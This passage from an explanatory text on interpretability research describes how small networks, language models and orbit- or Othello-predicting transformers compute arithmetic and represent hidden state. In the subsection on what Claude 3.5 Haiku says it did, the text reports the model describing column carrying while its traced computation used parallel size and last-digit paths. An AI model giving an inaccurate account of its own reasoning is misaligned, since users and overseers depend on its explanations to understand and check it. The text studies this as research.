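All these networks had a narrow task with a definite answer and a small set of symbols. They trained for a long time relative to the size of the task, and weight decay kept their weights small. Each of these conditions favours a compact formula, and altering them changes the outcome. When Nanda and colleagues reduced the modulus to 53, which left only 2,809 pairs, networks with the usual weight decay memorised the training pairs and never generalised. They generalised only when the researchers made the decay five times stronger.

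The training data can also determine whether a network learns an exact method. Random five-digit sums seldom contain long chains of carries, so a network that ignores them makes few errors. Quirke and colleagues identified the sums the network got wrong, added more examples of that kind to the training data, and gave the network more layers. This would be difficult for someone who did not know the correct answers in advance or could not tell which questions were hard.

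These networks are also exact only on the task they were trained for. The network that adds modulo 113 has no token for the number 113, and the circles it uses to represent numbers don't fit any other modulus. Like a child's multiplication table, it covers only a fixed range, even though it uses a formula within that range.

Researchers may also have an unrepresentative picture of what small networks learn, because they most easily recognise methods they already understand. Circles and carries are familiar from school mathematics, but most of the successful networks in the Clock and Pizza experiments had representations that nobody had yet explained. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took much manual effort, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. A language model learns arithmetic from text in which sums are a small part of what it has to predict,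 so it may not learn the same formula, even if it also represents numbers on circles.

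## How language models add numbers

Researchers have looked for the same circular method in language models trained on ordinary text, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group reports that the models use a collection of heuristics, and another reports a version of the Clock. A third reports two parallel paths, one that computes the approximate size of the answer and one that computes its last digit.

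Most of this work concerns models that treat a number as one token and answer short sums in a single pass. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The model therefore receives 226 as a single token, and it cannot line up digits in columns unless it has learned which digits each token stands for.

### A bag of number patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) examined four open models: two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", and kept only those that the model answered correctly. Their most detailed results are for the smaller Llama, which has 32 layers.

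To find the circuit, the researchers used activation patching. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's output with its output for an unrelated question, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how much the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. Only a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, had much effect. Each of these copied information about one of the numbers, or about the operation, to the equals sign. At that position, the MLP blocks in the second half of the network did most of the remaining computation. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards.

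The researchers then replaced the activation of each component outside the circuit with that component's average over many arithmetic questions. They compared the model's score for the right answer with its highest score for any answer, on a scale from 0 (every component replaced) to 1 (the intact model). The circuit reached 0.96. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone would answer 96% of questions correctly, because the measure compares scores and doesn't count correct answers.

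The model could still answer correctly with only 200 neurons per layer in these later blocks, about 1.5% of the total. Nikankin and colleagues recorded how strongly each of these neurons responded to different pairs of numbers, and worked out which answers its output weights made more likely.

Many of the neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Another does the same for results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts. A third neuron for results between, say, 130 and 160 would put 158 ahead. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem, and often supply information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers.

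The researchers listed such patterns by hand. They assigned a neuron to a pattern if there was enough overlap between the questions that activated it most and the questions that fitted the pattern. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers then set all the neurons assigned to one pattern to zero. For addition, accuracy fell to an average of 56% on questions that fitted the pattern and 86% on questions that did not. For multiplication, the averages were 80% and 89%.

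Removing one type of neuron leaves many answers intact because several other types support each answer. So for each question, the researchers also removed neurons from all the types that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit the question. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

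In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The researchers had expected the model to make mistakes on questions with too few matching neurons. On the questions it got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost, either because they responded too weakly or because their output weights did not favour the right answer enough.

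Pythia also built up its bag of heuristics gradually, steadily adding neurons from the final set between step 23,000 of training, when it first did arithmetic well, and step 143,000. In every saved copy tested from this period, removing the matching neurons destroyed the model's accuracy, so there was no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. The small networks that grokked modular addition, by contrast, first answered from memory.

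Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. They have strong evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that the neurons act as unrelated rules, because they sorted the neurons into types they had chosen themselves. A neuron also has to combine 226 and 68 in some way before it can respond to a result between 150 and 180, and listing the cases in which it responds does not explain how it combines them.

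### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The researchers focused on GPT-J because its neurons are simpler to analyse.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that nine quantities could describe most of what GPT-J uses about a number when it adds. One quantity grows steadily with the number. The other eight give the number's position on four circles, with two coordinates for each circle. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and on the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. Combining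 the steady rise with the period-10 circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which 3, 13 and 23 are directly above one another.

To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix's nine-dimensional approximation of the activation for a different number. At the most effective layer for each method, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the new number's full activation. A nine-dimensional summary built from the directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the entire activations.

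The helix therefore contains most of the information about a number that GPT-J needs for addition, but it does not completely describe how the model represents numbers. The statistical summary did better than the helix when the task was to multiply a number by 1.5 or to divide it by 5 and round down.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by a version of the Clock. In layers 9 to 14, attention heads copy the helices of the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 use these copies to build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine quantities for the sum described the activations at the end of the prompt better than a statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

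Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLP blocks combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the blocks multiply cosines and sines, as the angle formulas require, but they could not isolate this step. The evidence for the Clock therefore comes mainly from the calculation's inputs and outputs. The Pizza also starts with numbers on circles and ends with the right answer, so other methods could fit the same evidence.

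Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled individual neurons. About 1% of the neurons in GPT-J were enough to answer 80% of the questions. They fitted each of these neurons' inputs with waves that depended on the first number, the second number or the sum, using the same four periods. When they replaced the actual inputs with the fitted waves, the model was about 75% as accurate as it was with the actual inputs. The account fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well, and they think that model probably uses a modified method.

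### A rough sum and a last digit

Anthropic studied one of its own commercial models instead of an open one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

The researchers trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can recognise. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested their hypotheses by changing activations in the original model. They say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are among the successes.

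For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

- The first estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and this leads to a feature for sums near 92.
- The second finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

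The answer is then 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The model doesn't need to measure distances to find it. If the first path gives higher scores to numbers closer to 92, and the second raises the score of every number ending in 5 equally, then 95 gets the highest total.

This works if the rough estimate is less than five away from the true sum. Any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to the true sum, 95. But an estimate of 88 leads to 85, and 103 leads to 105, because those are the nearest numbers ending in 5. An estimate between five and fifteen away therefore gives an answer that is wrong by 10.

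Knowing the last digit makes a rough estimate much more useful. Suppose the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. Rounding the estimate to the nearest whole number would give the right answer only 16% of the time, but choosing the nearest number with the right last digit would give the right answer 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4, choosing by last digit would work 79% of the time.

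Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar difference in GPT-J. They fitted a straight line to the model's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of the variation. But adding numbers using only their positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. The circles may therefore correct errors from an imprecise representation of size.

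GPT-J's mistakes fit this explanation too. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Adding up the cosines for its four circles, as the small modular networks do for theirs, gives a reason for this pattern. If all four circles have equal weight, candidate answers score as follows.

| Error in the answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
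|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An answer off by 10 scores by far the closest to the right answer among the nearest few dozen numbers, because only the largest circle separates the two. An answer off by 100 gets the same score from the circles as the right one, so the model must use the steadily growing part of the helix to tell them apart.

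Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for these errors to be more common in such sums. They found that the model's scores rise and fall with a period of 10 and tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

GPT-J's errors don't confirm that Claude 3.5 Haiku works as Lindsey and colleagues describe, because the two are different models. But they do make it more plausible that computing a sum's size and last digit separately is a general solution. This method combines a heuristic with exact calculation. The model estimates the size and gets the last digit from a table of one-digit sums, which is exact if every entry is right.

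### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95. Its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when the researchers traced the answer of 95 in the same conversation, they found the same features for the rough size and the last digit as before.

The researchers attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its calculation to how it learned each one. It learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people describe carrying, but it learned to add quickly as gradient descent adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Training did not require the explanation to match the calculation.

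The two accounts differ in how they handle the carry. The explanation describes a sequence of steps, but the researchers found two parallel paths, with no separate step that carries a 1. Instead, the rough sum near 92 already includes the effect of the carry. The tens digits alone add up to only 80, and the estimate is in the nineties because it depends on the size of both numbers.

This is a single example, and the model gave its explanation after answering. If a model writes out the column method before answering, the text may be part of the calculation. The model would still have to add 6 and 9 within a pass, and the text would not show how it does so.

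### Months, hours and publication dates

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in academic references, where there is no plus sign. For example, the first volume of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This fits their account, since 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8.

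Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. The model represents the months as points on a circle, so moving halfway round would seem more natural. This would be addition modulo 12, which small networks can learn to do directly.

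The researchers tested questions about months, days of the week and hours, as well as ordinary sums. For each task, they searched for a small set of directions in the activations that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month. They checked each set by copying the values along those directions from one question to another. If a set carried only the starting month, copying its values from a question about October into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

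In the questions about months, days and hours, changing the starting point or the number to add in this way worked more than 95% of the time up to the MLP block in layer 18. Immediately after that block, it no longer worked reliably, and information about the answer had appeared. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. But the circle of months appeared at that point in the prompt only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

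The most direct evidence comes from exchanging activations between tasks. When the researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. When they copied from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100 in more than 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. Answers such as 114 would be expected if the copied activations specified the positions on the circles but contained little information about the hundreds.

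Copying activations also showed where some mistakes come from. The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where it has to convert the sum, 30, into June. Among the questions it got wrong, the activations still contained the right sum in 63% of the tests, which means the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues then traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP block. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all the other neurons in the block to zero reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, days and hours were among the same 28.

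The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group affects only the circle with the same period. Each neuron is like an arrow on that circle, with a fixed direction and a length that depends on the neuron's activation. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in the group with period 5 add up to one that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their periods, so no single neuron has to identify 22.

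This also suggests how Llama might carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. Each MLP neuron in Llama computes two quantities separately from its inputs and multiplies them to get its activation. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one quantity responded to the starting point and the other to the number to be added. For example, one neuron multiplies a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by a signal that the number to be added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The product picks out sums that also leave a remainder of 1. The angle formulas need similar products. For ordinary sums, however, both quantities responded to both numbers in every neuron, so the calculation is harder to interpret.

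The researchers also tried to change the answers by moving the activations to new positions on the circles. They trained linear probes on ordinary sums to find the circles, then used them to change the sum in questions about months, days and hours. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally changed as predicted, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal.

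An activation that large is far outside what the network normally produces, so the result is weak evidence about how it normally works. Feucht and colleagues take the need for such strong steering as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the calculation. Their experiment that copies the sum from one task to another avoids this problem because it uses activations that the model produced at normal strength. Setting neurons to zero, however, can also put a network in an unusual state.

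### One set of neurons for symbols, words and code

A model may solve "17 + 25 =" but fail on a word problem that requires the same addition. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether this happens because the model uses different neurons for the two questions. They tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, on symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code.

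For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much each one affected the answers. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and less when they were longer. The model therefore seems to use a core of important neurons for all three formats, and others mainly for one. The shared neurons also tended to respond to the same kinds of number pattern in each format.

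Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from how strongly the shared neurons are active, and that the model does not use a different circuit in each format.

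The result is good evidence that the later parts of the network can use these activations in any of the three formats. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original failures. Many of these neurons directly raise the scores of particular answers, so copying their activations from a successful attempt may come close to copying the answer. The failure could have happened earlier, for example if the model took the wrong numbers from the word problem and passed them to the shared neurons.

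### Training a model on its own circles

If a model uses circles to add, making the circles more accurate should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about months that required adding up to 95 months. The model answered every question correctly when the sum was no more than 12, but only 36.3% of all questions.

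They added a small set of trainable weights to the model and trained them in two ways, using only questions with sums up to 24. Ordinary training, which rewarded the right month, raised accuracy over all the questions to 71.9%. In the other version, the loss measured how far the activations for the starting month and the number to add were from their ideal positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. This loss did not depend on the model's answers, but accuracy still rose to 73.3%.

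Training the circles must have improved the model's accuracy more through some other change than by making the circles more accurate. When the researchers copied the improved positions from a trained model into the original one, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that inaccurate circles had caused the model's errors.

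Training the circles may have helped the model convert numbers to months. Feucht and colleagues had found that the model often reached the right sum and then named the wrong month, an error that more accurate inputs would not correct. Todd and colleagues did not establish which change was responsible. Their result supports the view that the circles are connected to the calculation, since training them improved the answers. It also shows that a researcher can improve a model by acting on an explanation that leaves out the main reason for the improvement.

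### Whether the accounts conflict

Suppose a neuron responds to every sum that ends in 5 and raises the score of every answer that ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, because it uses one feature of the question and cannot give the answer by itself. It could equally be part of the circular method. Three waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, each with a height of 1 and a peak at 5, add up to 3 for sums that end in 5 and to 0.5 or less for all other sums. A neuron that receives these waves and responds only to totals above 1 will respond to exactly the sums that end in 5.

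Ten neurons of this kind, one for each last digit, would add exactly modulo 10, even though each would be a narrow rule, like an entry in a memorised multiplication table. The two accounts also cover different parts of the process, since the bag of heuristics describes when the neurons respond and which answers they make more likely, while the helix describes how the numbers they receive are represented.

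The accounts do conflict if calling the neurons "heuristics" means that they are unrelated rules, each learned for its own set of cases. Unrelated rules could have gaps and overlaps anywhere, but neurons that are parts of one formula should respond regularly. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 should do so whether the sum is 15 or 95, and neurons for the other digits should behave the same way.

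Some existing results bear on this question, though none settles it.

| Observation | Expected from one formula | Expected from unrelated rules | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses within a neuron's pattern | Similar in all matching cases | Gaps in some matching cases | Nikankin and colleagues found gaps in Llama 3 8B |
| Replacing neuron inputs with fitted waves | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 75% of the accuracy in GPT-J |
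| Removing all neurons with one period | All sums become less certain in the same way | Particular groups of sums fail | Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, and probability moved to neighbouring answers |

The third result favours a formula. One of the two neurons responds when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when both numbers are even. Without these neurons, the model gave more probability to answers just above or below the right one. This should happen if the circle that separates odd from even stops working while the other circles still work. The first two results are harder to interpret, because gaps and lost accuracy could mean either that the neurons follow separate rules or that they carry out a formula imprecisely.

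Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for a single pattern, but this test cannot show whether a model adds by heuristics or by exact calculation. Without the neuron for sums ending in 5, a model would do worse on those sums in either case.

Neurons that respond to a range of results would provide a better test. A wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 165 is above 0.59 between 150 and 180, but also between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. A neuron that seems to have learned a rule about results between 150 and 180 may therefore be responding only to the height of the wave. If it also responds in the other two ranges, even weakly, it is probably using a circular representation of the number. If it responds only between 150 and 180, with sharp edges, a few waves cannot explain it, and it must also use the size of the number.

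A researcher could also shift the first number's position by the equivalent of adding 3, both around every circle and along the line. If the model uses a single formula, its answer should increase by 3 whatever the second number is, whereas with unrelated rules it should increase by 3 for only some second numbers. The test would need a shift of normal strength and many pairs of numbers that the researcher had not used to find the circles.

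The way language models add may depend on the model and the size of the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied numbers below 100 and found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, while Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000. Some models also split numbers into single digits. These models would have to combine several tokens before placing a whole number on a circle, or they might add digit by digit, like the small networks that learned to carry.

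## Predicting orbits and Othello moves with or without the underlying law

An arithmetic problem such as 226 − 68 contains all the information needed to solve it. In many other prediction problems, some of the information is hidden. A planet's next position depends on its velocity and the pull of its star, and the legal moves in a board game depend on where the pieces are. A list of past positions or moves gives this information only indirectly. A network that predicts such sequences well might have a world model, which represents the hidden state and the laws governing how it changes, or it might rely on regularities in the sequences themselves.

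Astronomers found the regularities first. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler showed that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted orbits very accurately, but they did not explain them or help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived them from laws of motion and a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance *r* between them:

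*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position.

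The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation in the positions. Compared with assuming that every planet stays where it is, the model had a mean squared error about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. They scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, so the network only had to learn that the force points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. A simple comparison method that was given the true state and used the two most similar examples did well, so the examples contained enough information.

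In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. The researchers took five samples of the predictions and treated each as a separate galaxy. They applied symbolic regression to each sample, using a program that searches for a formula that fits the numbers.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
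| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not include the distance at all. For the comparison method, symbolic regression found Newton's law in every sample.

The test shows that Newton's law does not describe the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues say that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but this reads too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a program that has to return a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no law. Different samples of erratic predictions would then give different formulas.

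Another difficulty is that a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network cannot work out the mass from the positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably. The formula for that network was *m*₁/*e*^*r*, in which the force correctly falls with distance, but much too fast when the bodies are far apart.

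Three commercial language models from 2025 did little better in a small experiment. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining points were poor. The models had almost certainly been trained on Newton's law, which appears in many physics texts, but they did not apply it.

### How the inductive bias probe works

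The force is only one quantity, and a network might fail to learn it for reasons that have little to do with world models. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data. A network with a world model should use it when learning a new task from a few examples, so it should treat two inputs alike if they lead to the same state.

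The simplest version has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a world model to test, which assigns a state to every input. In a board game, the input could be a list of moves and the state would be the resulting board.
2. The researcher invents many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state, for example by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
3. For each task, the researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on a few labelled inputs.
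4. Every copy then labels the same set of new inputs.
5. The researcher counts how often two inputs with the same state get the same label, and how often two inputs with different states do.

Suppose a lamp is off at first, and each press of a button toggles it. An input is a list of presses and waits. The lamp has two states, so there are four ways to label them with 0 or 1, and each labeling is a task. The examples in every task are "press", which leaves the lamp on, and "wait", which leaves it off. One network tracks the lamp's state, and another uses only the last item. Both can learn the two examples perfectly, but they label longer lists differently.

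| New input | Lamp | Label from the network that tracks the lamp | Label from the network that uses the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| press, wait, wait | On | Same as "press" | Same as "wait" |
| press, press, press | On | Same as "press" | Same as "press" |
| wait, wait, wait | Off | Same as "wait" | Same as "wait" |
| press, press, wait | Off | Same as "wait" | Same as "wait" |

The first network always gives two inputs the same label if they leave the lamp in the same state. If they leave it in different states, their labels match in half of the tasks, because two of the four tasks give both states the same label. The second network's labels match 75% of the time, whether or not the two inputs leave the lamp in the same state.

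The probe gives a score for each kind of error, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The network that tracks the lamp would score 1 on both, and the other network would score 0.5 on both.

An orbit's state consists of relative positions, velocities and masses, which vary continuously, so two inputs almost never have exactly the same one. The researchers used 100 tasks in which the answer was a weighted sum of these quantities. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

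A low score is evidence that the network does not use the world model the researcher tested, but it does not show what the network uses instead. The score also measures how the network learns new tasks, which may differ from how it predicts orbits.

### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. A transformer represents each token with a list of adjustable numbers that starts out random, so at first the tokens for 1 AU and 1.02 AU are no more alike than those for 1 AU and 40 AU. The network has to learn from the orbits which tokens represent nearby values.

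They fitted a linear probe to the token representations in the network that Vafa's team had released, to measure how well these encoded each bin's position. The R² was about 0.86. Because the bins cover 100 AU, even this R² corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A network that relied on these positions could not calculate the distance between the Earth and the sun, and so could not calculate the force between them.

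To find out what determines the quality of the map, they trained small networks on waves instead of orbits. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the results fitted the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15

A network needs about 14 times as many training tokens to learn an equally good map with ten times as many bins. Using fewer bins helped most, but too few make the predictions coarse.

The poor map plausibly explains the wrong forces, but the probe detects only information encoded linearly in the token representations. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form. The network predicted orbits very accurately, so it must have learned a great deal about which positions follow which.

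An obvious solution is to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu's team found that small errors accumulated when the network used its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted orbit took the planet into the sun or far away from it. They reduced the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, networks using ordinary numbers predicted more accurately than those using tokens, regardless of the amount of training data.

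### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the network did not encode the force precisely. Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's laws require only two. If the time step Δ*t* is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − *GM*Δ*t*² × **r**/*r*³

Here *M* is the sun's mass, **r** is the planet's current position measured from the sun, and *r* is the planet's distance from the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends that path towards the sun.

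In the simulations, *GM* is 1 and the time step is 0.2. A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) in the next. The force term subtracts 0.040 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

A network given 100 positions can instead use Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to the whole path and continuing along it. Even the slowest planets in the simulations complete an orbit in about 89 steps, so 100 positions cover at least one full orbit.

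Liu's team used linear probes to look for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and reported the best R² from any layer.

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The networks with longer windows also made better long-range predictions. With only two positions, a small error in one causes an error in the estimated velocity, which moves the prediction further off course at every step. If the current position is wrong by 0.001, a straight-line prediction will be wrong by about 0.05 after 50 steps. One inaccurate point among a hundred has little effect on a fitted ellipse.

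For a single planet and a fixed star, fitting an ellipse is exactly right, while the formula based on the force is slightly inaccurate unless the time step is very short. The force formula is more useful when something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a collision makes the planet in the example 10% faster, so that its new orbit takes it out to a distance of about 1.53. The force formula works again as soon as there are two positions from after the collision, but a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will still be using mainly positions from the old circle. The force would also be more useful for a task like the one Vafa's team set.

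Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned the force should perform better in situations unlike its training data. They call this speculation and did not test it.

### How far the reply succeeds

The two-position result comes partly from the design. When the star's mass is fixed, two positions a known time apart determine the whole ellipse, but calculating it is much harder than applying the force formula. Restricting the network to two positions therefore almost imposes a local law. Lemos and colleagues, whose 2023 work Vafa and colleagues cite, went further. They built Newton's laws of motion into their network and recovered his law of gravitation from orbital data.

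Liu's simulations also have only one planet per star, and every star has the same mass. The force depends only on the planet's current position, so the network never has to learn how mass affects the force. If the stars had different masses, the network would need at least three positions to predict the next one, because two give the planet's velocity but don't show how sharply its path bends.

The probes also don't show which quantity determines the network's predictions. For the network given 100 positions, they had an R² of about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. A causal intervention would be needed to settle this, and Liu's team did not report one.

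Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and changed other parts of the training. Their transformers were about as large as the original but were trained on only 100,000 orbits. In one version, the network was also trained to output each planet's angular momentum, which depends on the planet's position and velocity and stays constant throughout an orbit. The average squared error over 128 predicted steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, even though the network did not use the extra output when it made predictions.

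In a follow-up with five training runs, the version with angular momentum beat the ordinary network every time. But it beat a control network that had learned to output a quantity that is not constant in only three of the five runs, so it is less certain that using a conserved quantity in particular helps.

Christou and colleagues also repeated the force task, with 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force, with 1 for a force that always points at the star and 0 for one at a right angle to that direction. The ordinary network scored 0.34, and the best version scored 0.54. The best version measured positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own representation of each planet would change from one moment to the next. Its score was still far below the 1 that Newton's law would get, since the true force always points at the star.

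The version that was best at forces had more than twice the position error of another version on ordinary orbits. The force results come from one training run per version, but they agree with both earlier papers. Liu's team found that changes to the training can improve what a network learns about forces, and Vafa's team found that accurate orbits do not guarantee accurate forces.

### A board inside an Othello network

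Othello has simple, exact rules, so researchers can compare a network's internal state with the true state of the board at every move. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records where each disc was placed but not which discs changed colour, and one disc can change several times in a game.

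*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict moves from such lists. The version that researchers usually study has eight layers and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Although its training included neither the rules nor a description of the board, its top prediction is a legal move in 99.94% of positions, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026).

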